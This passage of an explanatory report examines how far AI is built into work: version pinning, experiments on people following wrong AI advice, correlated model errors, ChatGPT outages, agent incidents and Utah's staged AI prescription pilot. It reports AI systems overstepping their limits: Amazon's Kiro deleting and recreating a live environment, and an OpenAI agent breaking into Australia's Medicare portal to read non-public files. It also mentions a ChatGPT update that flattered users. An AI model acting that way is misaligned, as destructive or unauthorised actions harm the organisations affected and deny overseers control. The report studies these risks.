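Businesses that build a model into their own software have more control over which version they use. Their programs reach the model through an API, a connection for other software, and each request names a model. Some names always lead to the newest version. When OpenAI updated a model in February 2026, developers could get it as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports. Other names include a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", and refer to one version that the AI company does not retrain. Using a dated name is called pinning.

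Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft replies to customers. It can keep using the version it has tested while it tries the next one on a few hundred old letters. If the new drafts are at least as good, it can send 1% of new letters to the new version before moving the rest. This gives the insurer its own staged release, with tests that fit its work better than the developer's general ones. The drawbacks are that it gets improvements later and can't postpone the switch forever, because developers eventually retire old versions.

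Pinning a model version stops the model from changing, but not the systems around it. In 2025 a business that had pinned Sonnet 4 could still have its requests sent to the wrong servers. Where it bought access mattered more than pinning. At its peak, the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.001% on Google's. The three 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, so businesses that used the API directly avoided them.

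CrowdStrike's customers similarly lacked full control over content updates. A company that wants full control can run an open-weight model on its own servers and decide when anything changes, but it then has to find and repair faults itself.

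## Experiments and natural experiments: how far people depend on AI advice

Nobody knows how many people acted on ChatGPT's flattering advice in April 2025, but experimenters can show people advice that is sometimes wrong and record what they decide. In recent experiments, people accepted wrong advice in about 10% to 80% of cases, with specialists reading familiar slides at the low end and people solving trick puzzles at the high end. Other researchers have used chatbot outages to measure how much work slows down when people can't get the advice.

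### Physicians with a fallible assistant

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an AI assistant that answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions. They first gave their own answer, then read CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant any of the mistakes in CORA's answers.

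Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times. CORA's citations seem to have influenced whether they did. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. They were checking CORA's answers against sources that CORA had picked, a weakness similar to that of CrowdStrike's validator.

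CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians answered 48 of those 92 correctly on their own and 31 after reading CORA's answer. In the other 644, their correct answers rose from 473 to 577. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, more than the physicians who used it. Compared with accepting every answer CORA gave, the physicians prevented 31 errors and added 67. This doesn't justify removing the physician, because the study counted all errors equally and a physician may be better at catching the dangerous ones.

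Physicians working alone were right on 73% of the questions that CORA got right, but on only 52% of those it got wrong. So the questions on which an AI's answer most needs checking tend to be hard for the person checking it too.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that avoided this complication because its researchers chose which cases would have errors in the AI's suggestions. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and questioning its output. Half could consult error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

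The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

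Both experiments used written questions, and participants had no patient to examine or colleague to ask. Chanda and colleagues also made physicians commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, which probably helped them resist its advice. A busy doctor may read the AI's answer before forming an opinion, and would then have no earlier answer to defend.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

People without specialist knowledge seem to resist AI advice less. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave report three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, without knowing that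 hidden instructions sometimes made it give a confident wrong answer.

People with access to a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). In an experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports. In a later experiment, the researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. The payments and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

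A separate experiment used a model that was usually wrong on the questions, so trusting it was not a sensible shortcut. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16%. The share of people willing to admit that they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%, as people who would have left a question open gave an answer that was usually wrong.

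These results probably overstate how often people follow bad advice that matters to them. The puzzles are designed to mislead, and a mistake cost participants a few cents at most. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would surely ask more questions. In the earlier illustration of expected harm, one in five people acts on a seriously wrong answer, which gives 100,000 cases. At the puzzle rate of four in five, there would be 400,000, still far fewer than the 8.5 million machines that crashed.

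### Specialists who mostly resisted

Pathologists looking at slides did much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists assessed lung samples with and without AI. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those, or one in ten, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Pathologists can check the model's prediction against the tissue, which may explain much of the difference from the puzzles.

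In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, which the paper reports as about 7%. The rate must be higher among cases with wrong advice, because the 560 also include every assessment in which the advice was right. The experts switched from wrong to right only 29 times, so on this question the advice did slightly more harm than good. They didn't switch more often under time pressure, although their estimates were less accurate.

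Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though the notes might also look alike because the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed. The trial doesn't show how the physicians would have responded if the chatbot had made a serious error.

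### Why a checker who usually agrees catches little

Suppose an AI model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and a person approves or rejects each one. The middle row of this table uses the rates at which people followed advice in the experiment with 359 participants.

| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 100% |
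| Follows advice as the puzzle solvers did | 80 | 66 | 91% |
| Never makes a mistake | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The middle checker stops a fifth of the errors, but more than three quarters of this person's objections are to correct answers, so colleagues may soon learn to ignore them. A manager who looks only at the approval rate would see almost no difference between this checker and a perfect one.

A good track record makes the problem worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Real systems make fewer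 mistakes than this simulated one, which gives their users even less reason to stay alert.

It is partly reasonable to check AI advice less when it is rarely wrong. The lung model was wrong about once in 44 observations. If a careful second look takes two minutes (an invented figure), a pathologist who caught every error would spend nearly an hour and a half on each one found. Few hospitals would pay for that on every slide. *From model failure to system harm* argues that having a clinician present isn't enough unless they have the knowledge, mental space and authority to intervene. It also cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

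These experiments suggest that human checking, one part of integration depth, is a matter of degree. If people accept a chatbot's wrong advice four times out of five, the chatbot is more deeply integrated in practice than its lack of permissions implies.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A person who distrusts one chatbot can ask another, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because two good models will agree most of the time just by being right.

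One set of results, from the public model comparison Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. The other set, from the AI platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. In that set, two models that were both wrong agreed 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance.

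More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy predicted agreement better than having the same developer did, but on Hugging Face the developer mattered more. Kim and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, who also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other more than people's answers do.

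Comparing the models' agreement with random choice probably overstates how worryingly similar they are. Some wrong options tempt everybody, so two students who miss the same question often choose the same wrong answer. If the official answer is mistaken, good models will also agree on the right answer and both lose the mark, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Models have improved greatly since this study, and their agreement on the remaining errors could now be higher or lower.

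Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, the setting of Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 75% if every firm had used the same ranking and about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent and random. Some of the excluded 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

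Models still disagree in ways that matter. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found that a company's shares trade more heavily when AI models disagree about it, as one would expect if investors were getting different advice. It is therefore worth asking a second model, although its agreement with the first is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Stock trading while ChatGPT was down

Chatbot outages let researchers see what happens when millions of people lose access to AI advice, an experiment nobody could ethically run on purpose. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied US share trading during eight major ChatGPT outages, which occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell significantly. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts the drop at roughly 10% of average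 volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, gives about 6%. Both articles come from the researchers' own university, and neither explains the difference.

The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to understand news rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just published news. The researchers checked press reports to see whether other services had failed at the same time. Even so, either figure is surprisingly high for a product only a few months old, and with only eight outages, coincidence could have affected the results.

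*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) finds a similar effect among private investors. It examines 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During these outages, the volume of private investors' trades fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports further evidence of dependence, as private investors' trading began to follow the tone of AI-generated assessments after ChatGPT's release and did so less closely during outages.

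He also found that share prices were less volatile and moved together less during ChatGPT outages. The strongest common pattern accounted for 14.1% of the variation in returns within an industry during outages, down from 20.8% on comparison days. He concludes that ChatGPT gives investors similar beliefs, so that their individual mistakes no longer cancel out. He had no record of what anyone asked or which accounts used ChatGPT, so the findings are not direct evidence of shared errors in the real world. A fall in trading might also make prices move together less, whatever investors believed.

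The two studies differ on whether this is bad for markets. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading with AI made prices more informative in the long run. The other study, by He, found that some of the selling was an overreaction that later reversed. Both could be right if ChatGPT helps people read a company's accounts but also leads many of them to trade in the same direction at once.

### Programming without AI

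Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied how AI outages affect programmers, using public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run automated trading programs. The records show when someone releases a new program and what existing programs do. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). It was about as low two days later and seemed to rebound on the third day. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so the rebound only partly made up the shortfall.

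Programs already running carried on during outages. Those that profit from price differences between exchanges traded at 99% of their usual rate. They have to decide within milliseconds, and a request to a chatbot takes seconds, so AI could help to write them but not to run them. However, forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell to about a quarter of their usual rate in some comparisons. These sales depend on sudden price changes, and Wu leaves the drop unexplained. On Base, another blockchain, the effect on new programs was weaker. The number of accounts releasing programs fell to 88% of normal two days after an outage, and the number of new programs during outage hours across all AI companies did not change.

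Regular use of AI may reduce dependence on it in other kinds of work. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept working at their faster pace, presumably because they had learned from it. Programmers may be less willing to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, tried to repeat an experiment comparing work with and without AI tools, but significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without the tools. This shows a preference, not a measured loss of ability. In METR's earlier experiment, in the first half of 2025, AI tools had slowed experienced developers by about 20%.

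### Lost advice and crashed computers

ChatGPT outages cut trading by roughly 6% to 10%, a larger percentage than the 4.6% of the world's flights that airlines cancelled on 19 July 2024. But an investor who waits two hours usually loses little, and the exchange stays open for everyone else, while a cancelled flight strands its passengers and can disrupt later flights. Delta was still cancelling flights on the fifth day, whereas the programmers in Wu's study were releasing new programs at about their usual pace again after three days, though they had not made up for all the missed releases.

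AI outages are also far more common than failures like CrowdStrike's. Wu's registry lists 175 disruptions to OpenAI's services for developers between January 2025 and October 2026, each lasting from an hour to a day. They total 887 hours, or about 5.5% of the period. None seems to have caused anything like the emergency of July 2024. People who lose a service several times a month have good reason to keep another way of working, and Qiang Cheng, who co-wrote the trading study, told Lee that large financial institutions use several competing AI tools. Frequent outages also give people practice at working without a service, and airlines had no such practice at working without Windows.

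But an outage is the safest way for an adviser to fail, because users know they haven't had an answer. If ChatGPT had misread companies' results for those two hours, trading might not have fallen at all. Cheng worries about a market where nearly everyone follows one AI tool and the tool is wrong, and outages can't show what would happen then.

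## AI that can act: incidents where permissions mattered

In the chatbot experiments, a wrong answer could have an effect only if a person acted on it. An AI agent can take at least some actions without a person. Three incidents between December 2025 and October 2026 involved an AI system's access to other computers. Each affected the systems of one organisation, and the consequences ranged from an unavailable cost calculator at Amazon to a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

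### From advice to action

A language model produces only text, and the program around it determines what that text can do. A chatbot shows the text to a person. An agent checks the text for requested actions, such as running a command or sending an email, carries them out, and returns the results to the model, which then chooses the next step. The same model can therefore only give advice in one product and take actions in another, and the model's developer may not know how much power each customer has given it.

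Suppose a company uses a model to chase unpaid invoices. At first the bookkeeper pastes in a list, the model drafts reminders, and she sends them herself. Then the company gives the model tools, which are functions for searching the accounts and sending email, and credentials, such as a password or digital key, for logging in to the accounting system. The bookkeeper still approves each email, but approving 60 nearly identical ones a day is tedious, so she ticks a box that lets all reminders go out automatically. This is a standing permission, which covers future actions that nobody has seen. After a few months without a mistake, she also stops reading the list of sent emails.

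The model may not have changed during this time, but if it misreads an invoice, the result is now a wrongful demand to a customer instead of a bad draft.

Checking an agent's work afterwards is fine for actions that someone can undo. If the agent marks a paid invoice as unpaid, the bookkeeper can correct the entry later, but she can't take back a threatening letter the agent has sent to a customer. Agents also work fast, so one misunderstanding can lead to hundreds of actions before anyone looks. Approval in advance avoids these problems only if the person reads each request, and the experiments on AI advice suggest that people become less careful after a long run of correct answers.

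### Amazon: permission to delete

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lost access for 13 hours to a tool for tracking their spending. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. An environment is the set of servers and settings that a program runs on.

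Amazon disputed the newspaper's account. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users decide which actions it can take.

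Both sources have weaknesses. Amazon develops Kiro and would rather blame the settings. The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. But the two accounts are compatible. Kiro could have made a destructive choice that took effect only because someone had given it too much access. Amazon's explanation supports the claim about integration depth, since access controls are permissions. An engineer with the same access could have done the same damage, though most would hesitate before deleting a system that customers were using.

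The damage was small because little depended on AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they have spent. It failed in only one of Amazon's 39 regions, and customers' own servers and databases kept running. Permission to delete a service gives a program about as much power over it as possible, yet the damage here was small, so permissions alone are a poor guide to harm. The same permission over the system that runs customers' servers could have stopped thousands of businesses.

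The Financial Times also reported that several Amazon engineers were dealing with more urgent incidents each day, which the engineers blamed on job cuts. If they are right, Amazon had fewer people to check changes while its AI tools were making more of them.

### The Medicare portal: access nobody had granted

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task at the time (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026).

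The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Information Age reported in November that he called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The magazine's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages showing delays and worries in Canberra too.

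Engineers at Amazon had given an AI tool too much access, whereas the Australian government had given OpenAI's agent no access to the non-public files. How deep an agent's access goes therefore depends on what it can do in practice with its tools and internet connection, which may be more than anyone meant to allow. A model that could only give advice, working on the same research question, could have suggested looking at the portal, but a person would have had to go there.

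Albanese's view that the direct effects were minor is plausible, because a statistics website presumably isn't used to decide whether a patient gets treatment or a doctor gets paid. An agent with similar access to the payment system could have been far more dangerous. An agent reading a file is much harder to notice than a crashed computer. The delay is more worrying than the direct effects, because for about three months the government could not investigate what the agent had seen or warn anyone who might be affected.

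### Binance: attackers using the victim's AI

In late October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). In its own investigation, Binance described a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The company said internal AI tools had helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who work on its wallets, the systems that control its stores of cryptocurrency (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*).

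Unlike the CrowdStrike outage and the Amazon incident, this was an attack, and it didn't depend on the AI making a mistake. Someone who takes over an advisory chatbot can read its conversations and give its users bad answers, but someone who takes over an agent can also use its permissions. A company deciding how much access to give an agent therefore has to consider who else might control it, even if the model is very reliable.

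It is unclear how much the AI tool contributed. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The attackers had spent months on the theft and might have reached the engineers without the tool. Binance also has a reason to portray the attack as unusually sophisticated.

The theft was larger than the July 2024 outage's cost to the Fortune 500, which Parametrix estimated at $5.4 billion. The two sums measure different things, because a theft moves money to someone else, while a cancelled flight is a service that nobody gets. Still, a failure at one company can be very expensive if the access leads to money. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, which probably spared most of its customers. Replenishing the assets didn't recover the stolen coins, which the thieves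 were already exchanging for other currencies.

### One organisation at a time

CrowdStrike's file hit many organisations at once, but none of these incidents did. One team's access settings caused the Amazon incident. The Medicare breach involved one agent on one task, and the AI tool in the Binance theft was the company's own. None of the incidents was reported to involve an update to a shared model.

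Three incidents are too few to show that a simultaneous failure is unlikely, or even that none has happened. Such a failure would involve a fault in a shared model that many organisations have allowed to act. Two earlier kinds of problem were only partly similar. An OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users reached all of them within about a day, but the model could only give advice. Outages at OpenAI have cut off many businesses at once, but a model that is down takes no harmful actions.

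Such a failure might look very different from July 2024. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 companies use the same agent, 2,000 of them let it delete files without asking, and each of those 2,000 gives it 50 tasks a day. If a new version deleted the wrong files in one task out of 1,000, it would cause 100 harmful deletions a day, spread over nearly as many companies. Only about five would happen in 78 minutes, the time that CrowdStrike's faulty file was available. Each company would probably blame its own settings or staff, as Amazon did, and it could take weeks for anyone to find the common cause. The AI Incident Database has a "variant" category for incidents with the same causes and harms as a known case, but somebody has to recognise the shared cause before an incident can be filed there.

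The failure would be much more sudden if an ordinary event triggered it everywhere, as named pipes did for Falcon. For instance, a new version might misread dates on the first day of each month and delete current records as if they had expired, so all 2,000 companies could lose data on the same morning. The developer could restore the old version from its own servers within hours, but each company would have to recover its records from its own backups. If the agent also had permission to delete the backups, some companies would never get their records back.

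### Utah: a physician steps back in stages

Organisations can also give an AI system more power gradually. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah that lets its AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

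The company described three stages in a blog post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' part | When they would find a bad prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | Before the patient gets it |
| Second, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Within about a week |
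| Third | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Within about a month if it is in the sample, otherwise only if someone reports a problem |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives shorter intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The longer intervals are more likely to be right because they also appear in the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the pilot.

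Each move to the next stage requires 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. Software companies usually stage only the number of users who get an update, while Utah also stages what the AI may do before a person checks it. A licensed physician's name is on every prescription at every stage, so someone remains legally responsible, but from the second stage on, the patient may see the prescription before that physician does.

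### What the stages would catch

The first stage should catch common mistakes, but rare ones may not appear in it. If 5% of the AI's prescriptions were unsuitable, the chance of at least one among the first 100 would be over 99%, and two physicians could catch it. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of such a case would be less than 10% in the first 100 patients and only about 39% in the first 500.

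The 95% threshold is probably not very demanding. Nolla said that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations before the pilot. An agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally, although a choice between two similar creams matters much less than a missed pregnancy. Utah partly addresses this with separate rules called hard stops, which block the AI from treating certain patients or refer them to a physician. These rules cover minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and severe cases. To advance, the AI must not miss any hard stop.

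Utah has already had to correct one of its thresholds. Doctronic, a company in an earlier pilot, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so it could have qualified on one group of drugs and then renewed others it had hardly handled. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group before the AI can advance for that group. CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake when it relied on the success of its four earlier rules.

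### If the model changes later

The three stages test whichever model Nolla is using at the time. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford University, warned of "scope creep" when discussing the Doctronic pilot, meaning that once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny. Mello doesn't oppose such experiments, and she argued in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis because renewals add unpaid work for doctors and many long-term prescriptions change little.

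Nolla has to follow a plan that is part of its contract with the state. Any amendment needs written approval signed by all parties, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). How well this protects patients from an update that makes the model worse depends on whether the update counts as an amendment, and therefore on how precisely the plan describes the model.

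Suppose Nolla reaches the third stage and issues 2,000 prescriptions a month, and an update raises the share of unsuitable ones from 1% to 5% (these numbers are invented too). The monthly sample of 200 would contain about ten unsuitable prescriptions instead of two, so the physician would very likely notice, but by then about 100 patients would have received one. If the update instead caused a new mistake in one case out of 500, it would affect four patients a month, and the sample would miss all four about two times in three. The state would then have to rely on complaints. A patient with a painful rash would probably report it, but one whose cream did nothing might just stop using it.

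The safest response would be to send every changed model back to the first stage, but that would delay improvements, including corrections of known faults, and take up a lot of physicians' time. A less time-consuming method would be to run the changed model on the cases that physicians have already reviewed, look at every decision that differs from the old model's, and then have physicians approve the changed model's first 100 new prescriptions. This would catch many common faults but few rare ones.

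Nolla's restrictions on treatments are more durable than its test results. Utah prohibits the AI from ordering tablets such as isotretinoin, a strong acne drug, and requires fixed rules to enforce such limits. If those rules run outside the model, they would stop even a worse model from prescribing isotretinoin, though it could still choose the wrong cream.
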